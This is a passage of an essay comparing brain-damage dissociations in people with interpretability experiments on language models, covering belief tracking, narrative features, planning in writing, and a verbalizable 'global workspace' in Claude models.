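The markers record order of appearance. Bob is the first character and Carla the second, the bottle is the first object and the cup the second, and so on. The model answers the question in four steps:

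1. **Marking.** Information about order appears at the words for the characters and objects, in layers 20 to 34 of the model's 80.
2. **Binding.** The model copies these markers to the word for the drink. In layers 33 to 38, "coffee" carries markers meaning "second character", "second object" and "second drink".
3. **Finding the drink's marker.** The question mentions Carla and the cup, so the model copies "second character" and "second object" to the last position in the text. An attention head matches them to the markers at "coffee" and brings back only "second drink".
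4. **Fetching the word.** Between layers 52 and 56, the model uses "second drink" to find "coffee" again, and this time it brings back the word itself.

In the third step, the attention head compares two lists of numbers, a query from the last position and a key at each earlier one. It multiplies them number by number and adds up the products, and it takes most of its information from the positions with the highest totals. Suppose, with invented codes, that "first" is (1, 0) and "second" is (0, 1):

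| Word | Invented key (character, then object) | Total for "Carla, cup": 0, 1, 0, 1 | Total for "Bob, cup": 1, 0, 0, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "beer" | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| "coffee" | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 2 | 1 |

The question about Carla and the cup clearly matches the coffee. A question about Bob and the cup matches both drinks equally. The right answer is "unknown", because Bob did not see what went into the cup.

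### Testing the steps with a surprising answer

Prakash and colleagues tested this account by copying the model's activity on one story into its run on another, rather than by ablating anything. They then checked whether the model gave the answer the account predicted. In the story they copied from, Carla comes second and has coffee, while in the story they copied into, she comes first and has tea. The question is the same for both.

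Suppose the researchers copy the activity at the last position from the tea story into the coffee story. If that activity contains the word for the drink, the model should answer "tea". If it contains only the marker "first drink", the model should find the first drink in the coffee story, which is Bob's beer, and answer "beer". Beer is the wrong answer to both stories, so that result would be hard to explain any other way.

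The model answered "beer" when the researchers copied activity from layers 34 to 52, and "tea" when they copied it from layers after 56. The answer therefore changed just where the fourth step should take place. Each experiment used 80 pairs of stories that the model answered correctly without intervention. These results are stronger evidence about the steps than most of the ablation results above, because the researchers predicted a particular wrong answer and not just a drop in accuracy. They report similar results for two other models, with 14 billion and 405 billion parameters.

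### When one character can see another

Some versions of the story add a sentence such as "Bob can observe Carla's actions." In these versions Bob knows about the coffee, so the answer to the question of what he believes is in the cup should change from "unknown" to "coffee".

Prakash and colleagues think the model handles this with a third lookback. While reading the new sentence, the model creates a marker indicating that Bob can see Carla. One copy stays at that sentence, and another goes to the words that follow. When the model reaches the question, it matches the two copies, retrieves information about Carla, and uses it to answer the question about Bob.

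To test this, they took a story in which Bob cannot see Carla and copied in the model's activity from a story in which he can. In layers 10 to 23, copying only the activity at the sentence about seeing changed the answer. After layer 31, copying only the activity at the question and answer changed it. In the layers between, neither worked alone, but copying both together did. This would be expected if the model were matching two copies of a marker, because replacing only one would leave the pair mismatched.

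This part of the account is less complete than the rest. Prakash and colleagues have only initial evidence that the information the model brings back is Carla's position in the order of characters. With only two characters, "the person Bob can see" and "the other person" always refer to the same character. Stories with three or four characters could distinguish the two descriptions.

### Belief or bookkeeping

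The model may only be storing and retrieving facts from the story. In the stories without a sentence about seeing, it could use the same steps to answer "What did Carla put in the cup?", which has nothing to do with belief. Prakash and colleagues point out that earlier studies found models using similar markers to track which object belongs to which person or place. They see the lookback as a general way to find information in a text.

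The stories also test theory of mind only in a limited way. Nobody changes a drink once it has been poured, so a character can be ignorant but can't hold a false belief like Sally's. The model could answer "unknown" whenever the story doesn't link the character to the object in the question. The mechanism also appears to work on BigToM, whose more varied stories about what characters perceive, believe and want would better test mistaken beliefs.

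The third lookback is closer to what people mean by attributing a belief. To use the sentence about seeing, the model has to treat what Carla did as known to Bob, but not treat what Bob did as known to Carla unless she could also see him. This is a simple rule connecting what people see with what they know. But this story states who can see whom, and models failed on the story about the flower, where they had to work that out.

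The patients who failed with beliefs also failed with photographs, so people may use general machinery for beliefs too, and a general mechanism would not in itself make models different from people. The comparison depends on which tasks share the machinery. In the patients with damage to the left temporo-parietal junction, beliefs and misleading photographs seem to share machinery that memory for locations does not use, because these patients could still keep track of the swapped boxes. If the model uses the same lookbacks for beliefs and objects, damage to them should impair both. The evidence for shared steps is convincing, but Prakash and colleagues have not shown which tasks would fail if those steps were removed.

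### Beliefs and implied meaning

Understanding what people mean also requires some idea of what is in their minds. If someone looks at a kitchen covered in flour and says "How clean it is!", the listener must consider what the speaker knows and wants to convey. Brain imaging suggests that people do this partly with the same regions they use for theory of mind. In *On Emergent Social World Models*, Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) asked whether language models also use shared mechanisms for the two abilities.

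They first gave 48 models from seven families 22 sets of theory of mind questions and 16 sets of questions about implied meaning. The models' average scores on the two kinds of question had a correlation of 0.68, where 1 would mean that one score perfectly predicts the other and 0 that it does not help at all. One score therefore accounts for just under half of the variation between models in the other.

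Better models tend to do better on everything, so this correlation could arise without any shared machinery. Tsvilodub and colleagues therefore tested what predicts how well a model understands implied meaning, after controlling for its size and whether it had been fine-tuned. A model's theory of mind score was a better predictor than its score on two language tests, one of grammar and one of whether one sentence follows from another. This makes it less likely that the two abilities are correlated only because both depend on language, but both could still depend on general reasoning or on remembering what happened in a story.

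### Better localizers

The researchers next looked for theory of mind units inside 20 of the models. Earlier localizers had mostly failed to find units that mattered specifically for theory of mind, perhaps because they used only ten stories of each kind. Tsvilodub and colleagues used GPT-5 to write 1,400 new items, based on material from four brain-imaging studies:

- **False beliefs.** Stories about people's beliefs and desires, compared with stories about such things as outdated photographs and timetables.
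- **Communication.** Stories that require working out what a speaker intends.
- **Economic games.** Stories about players who must judge one another's intentions when dividing or investing money.
- **Moral judgement.** Stories about how responsible someone is for a decision.

The set about games has an unusually good control. In one story, Nora has 20 euros to divide and means to offer Ben half, but a computer glitch changes her offer to 1 euro. Ben frowns and rejects it. The target question is what Ben believes about Nora, and the control question is how much money he will have. Both questions follow the same story, so its length, vocabulary and events cannot explain a difference in the model's activity. However, the questions and possible answers still differ, so a unit could be selected because it responds to the word "believes" or to amounts of money.

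Using each set, the researchers selected up to 1% of the model's units, choosing those whose activity clearly differed between target and control items. They also combined the sets and tried a stricter selection method, giving eight ways of choosing units. For comparison, they chose the same number of units whose activity differed least between the two kinds of item. This avoids the problem with Jamaa and colleagues' bottom-ranked units, which responded more strongly to the control items.

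### What ablation impaired

Tsvilodub and colleagues set the selected units to zero and tested the models again. Averaged over all the models and methods, scores fell on both theory of mind and implied meaning, and fell further than when they ablated the comparison units. They call this suggestive evidence that models use shared machinery for the two abilities. "Suggestive" seems the right word, because the details are mixed:

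| Comparison | Estimated effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on theory of mind | 0.25 | 0.14 to 0.35 |
| Extra loss on theory of mind, compared with ablating the comparison units | 0.06 | 0.02 to 0.11 |
| Loss on implied meaning | 0.30 | 0.20 to 0.39 |
| Extra loss on implied meaning, compared with ablating the comparison units | 0.07 | 0.02 to 0.12 |
| Loss on the two language tests | 0.13 | −0.10 to 0.35 |
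| Extra loss on implied meaning, compared with the language tests | 0.17 | −0.07 to 0.41 |

The estimates are on the scale of the researchers' statistical model, not in percentage points. The extra losses are only about a quarter as large as the total losses, so most of the damage seems to come from setting any units to zero rather than from choosing units that respond to beliefs.

The effect on language is also unclear. The interval for the language tests includes both zero and a loss as large as the one on theory of mind. Tsvilodub and colleagues predicted that ablation would harm performance on implied meaning more than on general language, but the results did not support this. With only two language tests, the experiment may not have been precise enough to detect a difference. It does not establish that the models lose theory of mind and keep their language, as PF did on the videos.

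Only the units identified with the sets about false beliefs and economic games reliably harmed performance more than the comparison units when disabled. Tsvilodub and colleagues find it puzzling that those identified with the communication set did not, since that set should have been the most relevant to implied meaning. Unlike the others, its questions required the model to label a remark as literal, ironic, deceitful or meaningless, so the localizer may have picked out units involved in choosing a label.

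The researchers also tested whether some of the models could keep track of objects as their locations changed. Ablating the units selected for false beliefs or games impaired this about as much as it impaired theory of mind and the understanding of implied meaning. Performance on other tests, such as reasoning by analogy, did not fall as consistently. The selected units may therefore help to keep track of who and what is where, which is the kind of work the lookbacks do.

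This would be a difference from PF, DB and RH, who could follow the object when the man swapped the boxes but could not use the woman's mistaken belief to find it. But zeroing up to 1% of a model's units is crude and could easily damage two separate mechanisms at once. The lookbacks offer a more precise target. An experimenter could disable the attention heads that match the markers for who can see whom, then ask about a character's belief, an outdated photograph and the object's actual location in the same story. If the model got worse only at the belief question, it would have something more specialised for minds than anyone has yet demonstrated in these patients. If it got worse at the belief and photograph questions but not the location question, it would resemble the patients. If it got worse at all three, it would be using its ordinary record of the story to answer questions about belief.

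## Whether storytelling in models rests on what it rests on in people

Most tests of belief are short stories in which someone is wrong about a fact, such as where a marble is. Novels use the same situation at greater length, which is a reason to expect storytelling to depend on theory of mind, in people and in models. A storyteller also has to invent a setting and put events in order, and brain damage can affect these abilities to different degrees.

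### Imagining a beach

Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues (2007), in *Patients with hippocampal amnesia cannot imagine new experiences*, asked five men with amnesia to imagine ten situations, such as lying on a tropical beach or visiting a museum. The men had to invent something new each time and describe it in as much detail as they could. Their amnesia followed damage to the hippocampus on both sides of the brain. People need this structure, deep in the temporal lobes, to remember personal experiences. Ten healthy men of similar age, education and IQ did the same task.

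| Average score | Patients | Healthy men |
|---|---|---|
| Overall richness (0 to 60) | 27.5 | 45.1 |
| Where things are | 2.4 | 5.3 |
| Objects, people and animals | 4.9 | 6.5 |
| Thoughts, feelings and actions | 2.8 | 5.5 |
| Spatial coherence | 0.1 | 3.7 |

For the last row, the men chose statements that described what they had imagined, such as whether they saw a whole scene or separate images. The patients' scenes were fragmented. In *Attenuated Boundary Extension Produces a Paradoxical Memory Advantage in Amnesic Patients*, one patient with similar damage compared the experience to listening to the radio instead of watching television. Another said it was like having a lot of clothes and nothing to hang them on.

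The patients still knew what beaches and museums contain. When the researchers gave one of them photographs of relevant objects, a sound and a smell, he did no better. Hassabis and colleagues conclude that the hippocampus may supply the spatial setting that holds the details together. However, one of the five men imagined scenes normally despite severe amnesia, perhaps because some of his hippocampus still worked.

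### Telling a story from pictures

Unlike an imagined beach, a story needs events. Keven, Kurczek and colleagues (2018), in *Narrative construction is intact in episodic amnesia*, gave four people with amnesia and eleven healthy people a picture book about a boy and his dog searching for their escaped frog. The participants looked through it and then told the story as if reading to a child.

The patients did about as well as the healthy group at including the 30 main events and connecting each event to earlier ones. They mentioned the search less often, but this difference came from two patients, who also had lower verbal fluency or weaker executive function (the ability to plan and control one's actions). The other two were indistinguishable from healthy people on every measure.

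Keven and colleagues conclude that the hippocampus helps generate a story's details but isn't needed to bind them together. That seems to conflict with the case of the patient who still couldn't imagine a coherent scene when given photographs. But his photographs showed separate objects, while the picture book supplied whole settings and the order of events. Both results would make sense if these patients can follow a setting and a plot but have trouble making their own. The picture-book study had only four patients, though, so it could easily have missed a moderate impairment.

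Other evidence suggests that people with amnesia keep some ability to organise events. Evans, Clough and colleagues (2024), in *Temporal organization of narrative recall is present but attenuated in adults*, found that people with hippocampal amnesia still tended to recall a story in order, though less strongly than others. Mullally and Maguire (2014), in *Counterfactual thinking in patients with amnesia*, found that patients could rearrange events to work out what might have happened instead about as well as healthy people. Lynch, Keane and Verfaellie (2020) note that people with amnesia give fewer details even when they retell well-known narratives, and suggest that this might also depend on constructing scenes.

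Damage elsewhere in the brain can disturb how a story is organised. According to *Reduced temporal organization of narrative recall in adults*, people with traumatic brain injuries may tell stories that are incomplete, unclear or poorly connected. These injuries often affect several parts of the brain, so researchers can learn little from them about which part organises a story.

### Stories and other minds

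The patients who imagined beaches and museums mentioned half as many thoughts, feelings and actions as healthy people did. *Picture This*, a review of research on stories in film and language, reports that people with amnesia or mild Alzheimer's disease also tend to leave out characters' motives when they tell stories, so their stories become sequences of events with unclear causes.

This does not necessarily show that the same damage impairs theory of mind. *Imagining Other People's Experiences in a Person with Impaired Episodic Memory* reports that a patient known as H.C. had no trouble telling stories about strangers in photographs or imagining their experiences, but did have trouble imagining the experiences of familiar people. About half of the details in H.C.'s answers about familiar people just described the photograph, compared with 12.5% for healthy people. Some patients' stories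 may therefore lack motives because the patients produce less detail of any kind, or have fewer memories to draw on.

PF failed the belief tasks but could say how a story would have gone if its events had been different, so a person can apparently lose belief reasoning and still follow a plot. But answering questions about a plot is much easier than inventing one. Fiction and theory of mind may be less closely linked than the plots of novels suggest, and these cases don't show how well a novelist must be able to reason about beliefs or follow a plot.

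### Finding the parts of a model that respond to stories

Liu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms*, looked for parts of language models that contribute to storytelling. They began with narrativity, the degree to which a text has the properties of a story. Readers rate a passage from 1 to 5 on three dimensions:

- **Agency:** whether one or two characters run through the passage and experience what happens.
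- **Event sequence:** whether the events follow one another in time.
- **World:** whether the reader can imagine being there.

A passage's narrativity score is the average of these three ratings. The passages came from 18 genres, from fairy tales and memoirs to legal contracts and scientific abstracts. Human annotators had rated 394 of them, and three language models rated another 13,530.

The researchers used the larger set to find parts of GPT-2 Small, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B that were more active the more narrative a passage was. They kept every attention head, neuron and sparse autoencoder feature whose activity correlated with narrativity at 0.5 or higher. In Llama, this gave 28 heads, 4,157 neurons and 1,211 features (only 0.1% of the features available).

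They then ablated each set and measured how much worse the model predicted the next token in the passages that people had rated. The table shows the correlation between narrativity and this increase in error. The figures in brackets are for ablating the same number of random parts.

| Parts ablated | GPT-2 Small | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads | −0.01 (0.06) | 0.13 (−0.06) | 0.27 (−0.06) |
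| Neurons | 0.84 (−0.04) | 0.65 (0.02) | 0.65 (0.01) |
| Features | 0.83 (0.01) | 0.86 (0.07) | 0.84 (0.04) |

Ablating the chosen neurons and features clearly hurt prediction more on more narrative texts. But the researchers had chosen features that are more active on stories, and they ablated each one by subtracting its contribution from the residual stream. A feature that is inactive on a legal contract has no contribution to subtract, so ablating it changes nothing there. One would therefore expect more damage on stories, whatever the features do.

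Some of the features may have little to do with storytelling. One of those most strongly correlated with narrativity in Gemma, at 0.86, was automatically described as "punctuation and sentence endings". Stories may have shorter sentences than contracts, and so more full stops. Comparing the features with others that are equally active on stories for an unrelated reason, such as sentence length, would be a stricter test than comparing them with random features.

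### Losing the story or losing the genre

Liu and colleagues also asked Gemma and Llama to write. They used 450 pairs of prompts that differed only in genre, such as "Write a story about a teacher" and "Write an explanation about a teacher". Two other language models rated the results. To test the three dimensions separately, the researchers sorted the features by the dimension each was most correlated with, and ablated one group at a time. Adding their reported changes to Llama's original scores gives these averages:

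| What Llama wrote | Agency | Event sequence | World |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, undamaged | 4.05 | 3.27 | 3.28 |
| Stories, without agency features | 1.67 | 1.25 | 1.71 |
| Stories, without event features | 3.06 | 1.68 | 2.37 |
| Stories, without world features | 3.60 | 2.63 | 2.84 |
| Explanations, undamaged | 1.78 | 1.49 | 1.96 |

Removing the agency features reduced all three scores to slightly below those of an ordinary explanation. When asked for a story about repairing a bicycle, the damaged model began, "Repairing a bicycle is a task that requires patience," which suits an explanation better than a story. The model may still be able to tell a story but no longer respond to the word "story" by telling one, much like a person who misheard the request.

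The genre explanation cannot account for the results of the prediction test, in which the model was already reading a story and had no genre to choose. Liu and colleagues also had models choose the right ending for a four-sentence story, answer questions about personal blog posts, and take a science quiz that supplied a relevant fact. The quiz served as a control because it requires knowledge and reasoning but has no characters or plot.

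| Test and model | Accuracy before ablation | Loss without narrative features | Loss without random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story endings, Gemma | 82.7% | 11.6 points | 2.6 points |
| Story endings, Llama | 85.0% | 7.1 points | 0.7 points |
| Blog questions, Gemma | 42.6% | 6.2 points | 3.4 points |
| Blog questions, Llama | 81.2% | 2.0 points | 0.4 points |
| Science quiz, Gemma | 69.4% | 0.5 points | 3.1 points |
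| Science quiz, Llama | 86.9% | 0.5 points | 0.2 points |

The narrative features therefore matter for understanding stories as well as for writing them. Removing them made Llama's own writing much less narrative, but the model kept most of its understanding of these stories. Without the features, it still chose the right ending about 78% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

The story-ending test also compares the probabilities the model assigns to two whole sentences, while the quiz compares those of four answer letters. The blog questions have the same format as the quiz, so they make a fairer comparison. On those questions, removing narrative features lowered scores by only 1.6 points more than removing random features in Llama, and by 2.8 points more in Gemma.

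The researchers found the features using English text, but removing them also impaired Gemma's choice of endings in Russian, Chinese and Hindi. In Llama, the extra loss was significant only in English. If the features represent something as general as a sequence of events, they should matter in every language the model reads. Some of Llama's features may instead respond to how English stories are worded.

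### How well the parts fit a theory of narrative

The three dimensions come from the narrative theorist David Herman, and Liu and colleagues found that his distinctions partly match ones inside the models. Some features have descriptions that fit their dimension, such as one for "expressions of personal growth and emotional experiences" that was most correlated with agency. A simple classifier given only the descriptions could often identify a feature's dimension, scoring 0.53 to 0.58 against 0.33 for chance.

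The ablation results are less clear-cut. Removing agency features from Llama harmed event sequence more than removing event features did, and removing world features had the smallest effect on every dimension, including world. Texts with prominent characters usually also have events and a setting, so the three ratings tend to rise together. Sorting features by their highest correlation may therefore divide them more sharply than the model does.

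People with hippocampal damage seem to have most trouble with the setting, and can put events together when pictures supply them. In Llama, by contrast, the features tied to characters matter most and those tied to the setting matter least. This contrast may not reflect a real difference between people and models, because the two measures of setting differ. Hassabis and colleagues measured whether the parts of a scene fitted together in space. The judges of Llama's stories only had to say whether they could imagine being there, which they could do for a fairy-tale kingdom even if the story gave no details about where anything was.

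Some researchers have proposed that models make things up by using storytelling to fill gaps in what they know. If so, a model without its narrative features should prefer true answers more often. A further experiment tested this by ablating those features. On a test of common misconceptions, this raised accuracy more than random ablation did, by 2.5 points in Llama and 2.8 in Gemma. On a test of replies based on supplied information, Gemma got worse, and on a third test neither model changed reliably.

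This is decent evidence that certain parts of small models contribute more to stories than to other text, but weak evidence about fiction as people write it. The models wrote at most 128 new tokens, about a paragraph, and none had been trained to follow instructions. The results also form only a single dissociation, since Liu and colleagues did not look for damage that impairs the science quiz but spares stories. They could look for it by ablating the parts they noticed were less active on more narrative texts.

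### Planning a line and planning a story

A storyteller has to know where the story is going. A language model writes one token at a time, but it could still plan ahead. If the first line of a couplet ends in "tree", the model could start the second line without having chosen an ending and find a rhyme only when it reaches the last word. Or it could choose "sea" first and write a line that leads there.

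The Anthropic study that traced 36 + 59 also examined this and found that the model planned ahead. *Can We Fall in Love with AI Fiction?* (Elkins, 2026) describes how the model identified candidate rhymes, sometimes several at once, before it began the line. When the researchers suppressed the planned word or replaced it with another, the model wrote a different line that led to the new target. If the model had improvised until the last word, changing the planned word would not have changed the words before it. As in the experiments on beer and tea, the researchers produced a specific change in the answer, not just a drop in a score.

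Elkins accepts that this is real planning but argues that planning a whole story is a different problem. A good plot twist should surprise readers when it comes and seem inevitable when they look back. In *Pride and Prejudice*, Elizabeth is shocked to learn the truth about Wickham, but Austen has already shown him being evasive, and the truth changes how readers understand those earlier passages. A rhyme constrains only the next few words, whereas a twist depends on details that may be hundreds of pages earlier. A writer who doesn't know in advance which details will matter can go back and add them, but a model that writes a novel in one pass cannot.

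The evidence for this argument is indirect. In one benchmark that Elkins cites, models judged claims about novels with 59.8% accuracy when a single sentence could settle the claim, but with 41.6% accuracy when they had to combine evidence from across the book. The benchmark tests reading rather than writing, and newer models may do better. In another study, one model wrote 11,800 stories from the same prompt, and in most of them someone in a small town solves a minor problem by reconnecting with tradition. But a dull plot could result from the model's training or the prompt rather than an inability to plan. Elkins makes a similar point, noting that the same model wrote very different fiction depending on how people used it.

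Novelists outline, draft and go back to plant clues. A model that writes straight through is more like a person improvising a bedtime story. A fair comparison with a novelist would use a model that can also outline and revise. Elkins found that repeated planning and revision with a human involved worked best. As with long sums, a failure in one pass may reflect how people use the model, and it leaves open whether the model itself plans beyond a single line.

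Researchers could adapt the rhyme experiment to test how far ahead a model plans a story. They could let the model write the first half of a mystery and look for activity that represents who the thief will turn out to be. If that is the gardener, they could change the activity to represent the cook instead. If the model planned the whole story, it should start to leave clues about the cook well before the ending. If only the final scene changed, the plan would have been much shorter.

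### Damaging belief tracking and storytelling separately

None of these experiments on models shows whether storytelling uses the mechanisms for tracking beliefs. The agency score doesn't measure this, because a character can appear throughout a passage without anyone having to work out what the character believes. The direct test is to damage each ability in turn, in the same model, and measure the effect on the other.

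The first half would ablate the attention heads that Llama-3-70B-Instruct uses to look up what a character can know. The model would then write and complete two kinds of story. In one, the plot would depend on a mistake, such as a woman hiding a letter from a man who has already read it. In the other, a storm would destroy a bridge and the characters would have to find another way across. If only the first kind got worse, the model would be using belief tracking in fiction when the plot depends on what characters believe. If both got worse, the heads might just keep track of who and what is in the story, as the evidence from the last section suggests they could. An easy first step would be to sort the existing story-ending questions by whether the right answer depends on what someone believes.

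In the second half, the researchers would ablate the narrative features and ask the model questions about beliefs. A belief test is itself a story, so a model that had trouble reading stories would fail it even if it could still reason about beliefs. To control for this, the researchers would need to ask two questions about the same passage, such as where Sally will look for the marble and where the marble is. Only a larger drop in accuracy on the first question than on the second would count as damage to belief tracking. They would also need to find the narrative features again in a model large enough to answer both questions reliably, and to leave out the ones that respond to full stops.

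Storytelling and reasoning about beliefs seem to be partly separate in people. They would be partly separate in a model too if ablating its belief heads damaged the story about the letter but not the one about the bridge, and ablating its narrative features damaged both stories but left it able to say where Sally will look.

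## Removing a model's reportable concepts

The experiments so far divided abilities by subject, such as language and arithmetic. Abilities also divide into those that people use deliberately and can describe, and those that run automatically. For example, people with blindsight have brain damage that leaves them, by their own account, unable to see anything in part of their visual field. Yet they do better than chance when asked to guess where an object in that area is, so they can act on visual information that they cannot report. This is only a single dissociation, and it might arise because a weak signal is enough for a guess but not for a report.

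Global workspace theory, which Bernard Baars proposed in 1988, offers an explanation for this kind of division. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) describes the theory as follows. The brain has many specialised processors, such as those for vision and movement, that work in parallel and without awareness. A small amount of information at a time enters a shared workspace, which broadcasts it to all the processors. A person can then talk about it, hold it in mind and reason with it. Dehaene, Naccache and Jean-Pierre Changeux proposed that this workspace consists of neurons with long connections across the brain. According to the theory, a patient with blindsight guesses from information that never enters the workspace. Not all researchers accept the theory.

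In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar division in Anthropic's models, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5. They take no position on whether the models have experiences.

### Finding the words a model could say

They began by looking for concepts that a model is in a position to name, whether or not it is about to name them. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, measures how small changes inside the model affect what it may say later. For each layer, they calculated

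*J* = average of ∂*f*(*t*′) / ∂*h*(*t*), over 1,000 texts and all positions *t*′ ≥ *t*,

and then used *J* to turn the model's state at that layer into a list of words:

lens(*h*) = softmax(*W* × norm(*J* × *h*)).

The symbols mean the following:

- *h*(*t*) is the residual stream at position *t* after the chosen layer.
- *f*(*t*′) is the residual stream after the final layer, at the same position or a later one.
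- ∂*f*/∂*h* is the Jacobian, a table of how fast each number in *f* changes as each number in *h* changes.
- *W* is the table that the model itself uses to turn its final state into a score for every token. Before this step, "norm" rescales the state. Afterwards, "softmax" converts the scores into probabilities.

Averaging across texts separates a direction's general effect on a word from its effect in one particular text. Suppose a small push in some direction changes the score for "spider" at a rate of 3 in one text, 1 in another and −1 in a third. The average is 1, so the direction generally makes "spider" more likely. If a direction did this in only one unusual text out of many, its average would be close to zero.

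When the model reads "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The lens shows readable words like this from about 38% to about 92% of the way through the model. After that, it mostly shows the next token.

The lens gives every token its own direction at each layer. The J-space is the set of states formed by adding a few of these directions, usually no more than 25. The part of the model's actual state that lies in the J-space never accounts for more than 10% of the variation in activity. The lens misses concepts that have no single token, such as "prompt injection", which shows up as two separate words.

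### Swapping one concept for another

To replace one concept with another, the researchers measured how much of each word's direction was in the model's state and exchanged the two amounts:

new *h* = *h* + (*b* − *a*)*s* + (*a* − *b*)*r*.

Here *s* and *r* are the directions for the two words, and *a* and *b* are their amounts. If the state contains 3 units of "spider" and 0.5 of "ant", the new state contains 0.5 of "spider" and 3 of "ant", and everything else stays the same. This swap changed the model's answer for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs from 8 to 6. On a set of 50 two-step questions, such swaps produced the answer matching the swapped-in word in 70% of trials.

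The researchers also tested whether the J-space matters more than the rest of the model's activity. They found each concept's overall representation without using the lens, split it into a part inside the J-space and a part outside, and swapped each part separately. In one test, the model picked something in a category, such as a sport, and then named it. The other test used 90 two-step questions.

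| What they swapped | New item among the five likeliest answers | Two-step answer changed to match |
|---|---|---|
| The word directions themselves | 88% | 60% |
| The part of the concept inside the J-space | 59% | 61% |
| The part outside | 5% | 28% |
| The part outside, with the concept's J-space activity held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The lens selects directions by their effect on the model's output, which makes the naming result less surprising. The two-step result is more informative because the lens's definition does not require the model to use these directions for reasoning.

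The swaps might also work because the direction for "France" already contains some of the direction for "Paris". Swapping the country would then change the capital without any reasoning from one to the other. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues compared swapping the intermediate concept with swapping the answer itself. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier in the model, as one would expect if the model uses it to work out the answer.

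An independent test gave a less clear result. Anthropic published several invited responses to the study as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). In one, Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, reports repeating some of the experiments with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B. On two-step factual questions, swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy and included closely related pairs like France and Paris.

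Nanda considers the core claims replicated. The experiments on multilingual questions and on recognising typing errors worked, but swapping concepts had a weak effect on what the model reported. The attempts with poetry and arithmetic failed, perhaps because of experimenter error or because Qwen is a weaker model. This is good evidence that the lens detects something real in a second family of models. But Nanda does not list the Spanish swap or the large ablation described below, which are the main evidence for a division between automatic and deliberate processing.

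### Writing Spanish and calling it French

Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 passages whose language was obvious but never named. They then replaced the direction for that language with another's. When they replaced Spanish with French, the model identified a Spanish passage as French. When asked for a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, it answered Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. It also still detected when a French sentence interrupted the Spanish.

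The results were similar for all eight passages. The name of the language appeared in the J-space about equally often in every task, so its presence there did not show whether the model was using it. Medler and colleagues found much the same with single units.

One weakness is that the researchers made the swap only at the tokens of the question. The passage was still full of Spanish words, which the model could use to continue it. Changing a single concept might not outweigh those words, even if the model normally used that concept when writing.

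A second experiment avoids this problem. Models track how many characters a line contains, which helps them predict where it will break. Given a passage with lines of a fixed width, the model broke its own lines at about the right place, yet no numbers appeared in the J-space. When asked how long the lines were, it answered 46, and numbers did appear. Replacing the numbers in the forties with numbers in the sixties, at every position, changed the answer to 65. When the model was asked for only the first letter of the length, the same swap changed its answer from F to S. The swap did not affect where the model broke its lines. This is expected if the J-space held no count to replace, but it means that the model was using a count kept somewhere else.

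Like a patient with blindsight, the model acts on information that is not in the form it uses for reports. But the model can put the information into that form when a question requires it, which the patient cannot do.

### Removing the strongest concepts

Each swap changed one concept or one group of related numbers. In a much larger ablation, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active word directions at every position, across a range of layers. They kept the directions for any words among the ten most likely next tokens, so that the model could still output its answer. They tested the ablated Claude Sonnet 4.5 on fourteen tasks and compared it with a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, without the ablation.

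| Effect on Sonnet 4.5 | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Little or no loss, even with the most layers ablated | Multiple-choice knowledge questions, finding the odd one out, finding an answer in a passage, judging sentiment, judging whether a sentence is acceptable |
| Fell well below undamaged Haiku 4.5 | Two-step questions, general-knowledge quiz questions, analogies, decoding a cipher, translation, summarising, writing sonnets |
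| Depended on how the model answered | Mathematical word problems, which suffered much less when the model wrote out its steps than when it answered directly |

The ablation reduced accuracy on the two-step questions from nearly perfect to nearly zero. It disturbed the model's predictions on ordinary text much less, so the model had not simply broken down, as the models that wrote "foolfoolfool" had.

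Difficulty could still explain the result, since most of the tasks on which performance fell seem harder than those on which it held steady. A control that removed random directions instead tests whether the word directions matter more than others, but it cannot show whether the affected tasks were just easier to disrupt.

After the ablation, Sonnet did worse than Haiku on seven tasks but stayed close to its original level on five. A general loss of ability would probably have lowered its scores together. If unablated Haiku does clearly worse than the original Sonnet on any of those five tasks, as seems likely for the knowledge questions, then a single scale of general ability can't explain both results.

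The word problems are a second useful comparison because both versions used the same questions. Gurnee and colleagues think that when the model writes out the steps, it does not have to hold them in the J-space. That fits the earlier evidence on column addition. But writing out the steps also makes each one easier, so this comparison does not fully control for difficulty either.

The form of the answer may also matter. In the five tasks where the model kept its score, it had to choose among a few options or find words in a passage. In the seven where its score fell, it had to produce its own answer. The quiz results are especially hard to explain by dividing processing into automatic and deliberate. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, lists recalling simple facts among the things that do not involve the J-space, yet the model did badly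 on the quiz and kept its score on multiple-choice questions. Researchers could test whether the form of the answer matters by giving the model the same quiz questions with four possible answers. It cannot explain everything, though, because continuing a Spanish passage also requires the model to produce its own words.

The claim that automatic tasks survive the ablation also risks being circular. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that one could define an automatic task, for a language model, as one that does not need the J-space, and such tasks would survive the ablation by definition. The claim is informative only if researchers decide which tasks are automatic before they test them.

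### A single dissociation

The large ablation impairs two-step reasoning but spares judgements about grammar, so it shows only a single dissociation. The Spanish swap also shows only a single dissociation, because it changes the model's report of the language but not its writing. A double dissociation would also require damage that leaves the model able to name and reason about the language but unable to keep writing in it.

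One way to look for this would be to swap the part of "Spanish" outside the J-space while holding the part inside fixed. If the model then began to write French but still called the passage Spanish, the two results together would form a double dissociation. A negative result would be harder to interpret, because the J-space may get its information from the same processing the model uses to write. Damage to that processing would then impair both abilities even if the J-space were a separate system.

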